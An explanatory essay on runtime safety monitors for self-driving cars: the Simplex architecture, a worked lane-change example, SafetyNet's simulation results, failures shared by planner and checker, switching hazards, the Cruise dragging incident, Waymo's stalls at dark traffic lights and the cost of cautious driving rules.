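Nobody can predict every decision of a large neural network, and tests cover only some of the situations the car will encounter. Engineers can instead limit which of its decisions the car carries out by adding a runtime monitor, a simpler program that checks each plan while the car is driving and can override it. An assessor then has to understand the monitor's rule and what the car does when a plan breaks it, even if the plans are hard to predict.

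### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but can't prove anything about a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list within a time limit, without adding, changing or deleting items. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program may need 499,500.

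Driving has no such quick test of whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead tests whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even though it may not be the best one. The Boeing 777 works this way, with a complex normal controller and a secondary controller that uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each application.

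*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposes a similar arrangement for cars, called a monitor and actuator pair. The "actuator" is the learned driving software. The monitor is conventional software responsible for all the safety requirements, so if it works, mistakes by the learned software can make the ride unpleasant but not unsafe. When the monitor detects a violation, it shuts the pair down, and another program carries out a short "safing mission", pulling over to the roadside or stopping in the lane. This program can be fairly simple because it only has to stop the car, and little else is likely to fail in those few seconds.

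When an automated driving system cannot continue safely, it ends the mission in a stable state called a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, this state need not be the least risky option, because the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

### One lane change, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres behind a lorry doing 15. A second car is in the lane to the left, 60 metres behind the first and travelling at 25 metres per second.

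1. The planner, a neural network, proposes moving left.
2. The checker applies the following-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. With the same parameters as before, the approaching car would need a gap of about 72 metres.
3. The gap is only 60 metres, so the checker rejects the plan and asks for another.
4. The checker also calculates that the car must stay at least 51 metres behind the lorry. The gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second, so the planner has about 1.7 seconds to propose something acceptable.
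5. If it doesn't, the fallback keeps the car in its lane and brakes.

An engineer may not know whether the network will propose a lane change, but can predict that the car won't make one where the monitor forbids it. This prediction depends on the monitor working as designed, which is easier to prove than properties of the network. A monitor could use the conditions from Ishii's proved model of Autoware's controller.

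The checker also has to allow for withdrawing approval partway through a lane change. If the car is halfway across the line, the instruction "stay in lane" is ambiguous. The checker should approve a lane change only if, at every stage, the car could safely either finish it or return to its original lane.

### What a checker prevented, and what it cost

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of such a system at Level 5, a self-driving division owned by Toyota. The planner was a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving. The checker rejected any plan that exceeded limits on acceleration and steering, broke certain traffic rules, or came too close to the predicted path of another road user. The fallback then generated several simple manoeuvres, such as keeping a set distance or making an emergency stop, and used the acceptable one closest to the network's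 plan.

In simulations based on recorded drives, the results per 1,000 miles were:

| Event | Planner alone | With checker and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checker prevented 95% of the collisions, which included coming within 5 centimetres of something. Uncomfortable braking also fell, probably because the checker rejected jerky plans. But the checker also led to a 29.5% rise in passive driving, in which the car went much slower than the recorded human driver and fell behind.

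The researchers then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers. The fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. An engineer who wanted to predict this car's behaviour would have to study the fallback as a regular part of its driving as well as an emergency system.

Even with the checker, the simulated car had a collision about every 220 miles, far too often for a driverless service. In one failure, the network drove the car close to the centre line, which the checker allowed because it had no rule about staying away from the line. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance.

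Vitelli and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that the checker makes even poorly trained planners safe to use. Their simulations took the scene from recorded perception output, so they could not show what happens when perception misses a pedestrian.

### Checkers in current vehicles

Several companies have since described similar arrangements. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which still needs a supervising driver, runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional driving system. In January 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator lets the network drive when confidence is high and otherwise returns control to the conventional system. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that software in its cars checks the paths its learned models generate. Mobileye has published a design in which a "guardian" chooses between a primary system and a fallback.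 Tesla has disclosed much less about whether separate software can override its network.

These descriptions don't give the full rules or how often the checker intervenes, so outsiders can't tell how tightly it limits the network. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance as an open challenge for end-to-end driving.

### Errors that the planner and checker share

If the checker gets its list of obstacles from the planner's perception system, neither can account for a pedestrian that system misses. Designers can give the checker its own simpler detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses one that looks for solid objects in lidar readings without trying to classify them. Geometry guarantees that it detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If that minimum were 20 centimetres plus 1 centimetre per metre of distance,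 the checker would be guaranteed to detect a 30-centimetre object only within 10 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared would have to drive at no more than about 39 km/h to stop in that distance, even if it responded instantly.

Bansal and colleagues tested this checker in CARLA with an end-to-end network called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs and the checker stopped the car in all ten.

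The researchers then put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless. The car finished every run with the network alone but only one in ten with the checker, because the checker could not determine which lane the obstacle was in and kept stopping the car. When they gave the checker the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven in ten.

This improvement makes the checker depend partly on the software it is checking. Suppose the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane. In this invented example, the lane error alone causes a dangerous action 20% of the time, the missed obstacle would cause one 50% of the time if nothing caught it, and the lane error misleads the checker 40% of the time. The paper's formulas then give a 60% chance of a dangerous action without a checker, 20% with the original checker and 36% with the one that uses lane data.

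Bansal and colleagues prove that the new checker is as safe as the old one as long as lane detection is correct. They treat lane and obstacle detection as independent, but in their experiment both come from one network and the same sensors, so the same problem could make both fail. Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) recommends that a safety case for a Simplex design examine everything the two sides share, including sensors, power and processors. The safety case should also show that the checker detects hazards early enough for the fallback to work.

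### Hazards of switching

A sudden switch to the fallback can itself be dangerous. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when the checker mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A driver 20 metres behind at the same speed takes one second to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car stops in 25 metres, and the driver behind hits it at 36 km/h. If the fallback had braked at 4 metres per second squared, the driver behind would have stopped in time, but the car would have needed 50 metres to stop for a real obstacle.

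Control can also pass back and forth. If the checker takes over at a gap of 40 metres and returns control at 40.1, the car may brake and accelerate repeatedly. Designers can prevent this by returning control only at, say, 50 metres. The car's response at 45 metres then depends on whether the checker has recently intervened, which a passenger cannot know.

In Bansal and colleagues' design, the checker can first send the planner the obstacle's location and let it plan again. They tested this in another simulator, nuPlan, and the car avoided an emergency stop and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. Replanning worked only when the planner started to change lanes early enough.

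### The Cruise pull-over manoeuvre

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman reconstructed the events from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

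| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| -0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| -0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by starting to stop the car |
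| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent found that the Cruise robotaxi would have avoided the collision if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. But the fallback manoeuvre caused the dragging. The software had misjudged the collision, so it pulled the car over to reach a minimal risk condition. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop instead of continuing.

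Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman regards the case as evidence that engineers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as implementation faults. The fallback depended on accurate perception when the car's body was blocking much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. The check that finally stopped the car measured only wheel slip, so it did not need to recognise a person. Without it, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

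Koopman argues that the software had enough recent information about the pedestrian to require a person's approval before the car moved again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that the cars would stay still after certain crashes.

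Regulators struggled to learn what the fallback had done. The Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024) found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise intended to disclose the dragging by playing a video, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

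### Stopping at dark traffic lights

Staying still and asking a person for help can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark lights and stayed there, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and some cars waited too long for an answer.

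Suppose remote staff can answer 200 requests for help a minute and normally receive 50. If a power cut raises this to 400, 2,000 requests are waiting after ten minutes, and a new one takes another ten minutes to reach the front. A safety test of one car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal this delay, which arises only when many cars need help at once.

Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. It said the confirmation requests were a precaution from its early deployment that it was now adapting to a larger fleet. Removing a request also removes a chance for a person to catch a mistake, although in the Austin school-bus case the remote assistant made the mistake.

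### The price of predictable caution

A simple rule is easier to predict than a learned planner, but it can leave a car stuck. Suppose a car's rule for joining a busy road requires an eight-second gap, while a typical human driver accepts six. If traffic arrives at random with an average gap of *m* seconds, a car that needs a gap of *T* seconds waits on average *m*(*e*^(*T*/*m*) - 1) - *T* seconds.

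| Average gap in traffic | Wait for a six-second gap | Wait for an eight-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 13 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 32 seconds | 99 seconds |

The two extra seconds more than double the wait, and the added delay grows with the traffic. Trautman and Krause described a related difficulty, the "freezing robot" problem, in 2010. A robot that allows for everything each person in a crowd might do can find no path it considers safe, so it stops, although a person would get through because others make room. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing driving monitors focus mainly on collisions, staying on the road and whether a manoeuvre is possible. Like the stop-sign formula, those checks could accept a car that never moves off.

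Other people can also take advantage of a cautious car. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball modelled crossing the road as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. With human drivers, pedestrians hold back partly because a driver might be distracted or unwilling to stop. Suppose a pedestrian would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a collision to save ten seconds. She would wait if human drivers failed to stop one time in 10,000, but step out if driverless cars failed one time in ten million. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act "with impunity" around such cars, which might make city streets better for walking but would slow the cars down.

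Fox, Camara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2018 with a model in which a car and a pedestrian approach each other step by step. If the pedestrian knows that the car will always give way, the car makes no progress. A small chance that the car won't give way solves this in the model, but a company could hardly defend programming a car to hit people occasionally.

Evidence from the street that people exploit driverless cars' caution is mostly anecdotal. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, a tactic that relied on the cars responding predictably. In 2024 two men there stood in front of a Waymo car to harass the woman inside, and the car stayed put. We can't tell from these incidents how often ordinary pedestrians take advantage of the cars. Caution also affects other drivers, and in 2025 Waymo managers told reporters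 that they had made the cars more assertive because passive driving disrupted traffic.

A more assertive car can still follow a fixed rule. At the junction, it might require an eight-second gap at first and accept a six-second gap after waiting half a minute. The checker can enforce both limits, and an engineer can say in advance which one applies. But a driver approaching on the main road doesn't know how long the car has been waiting, so she can't tell whether it will pull out in front of her.
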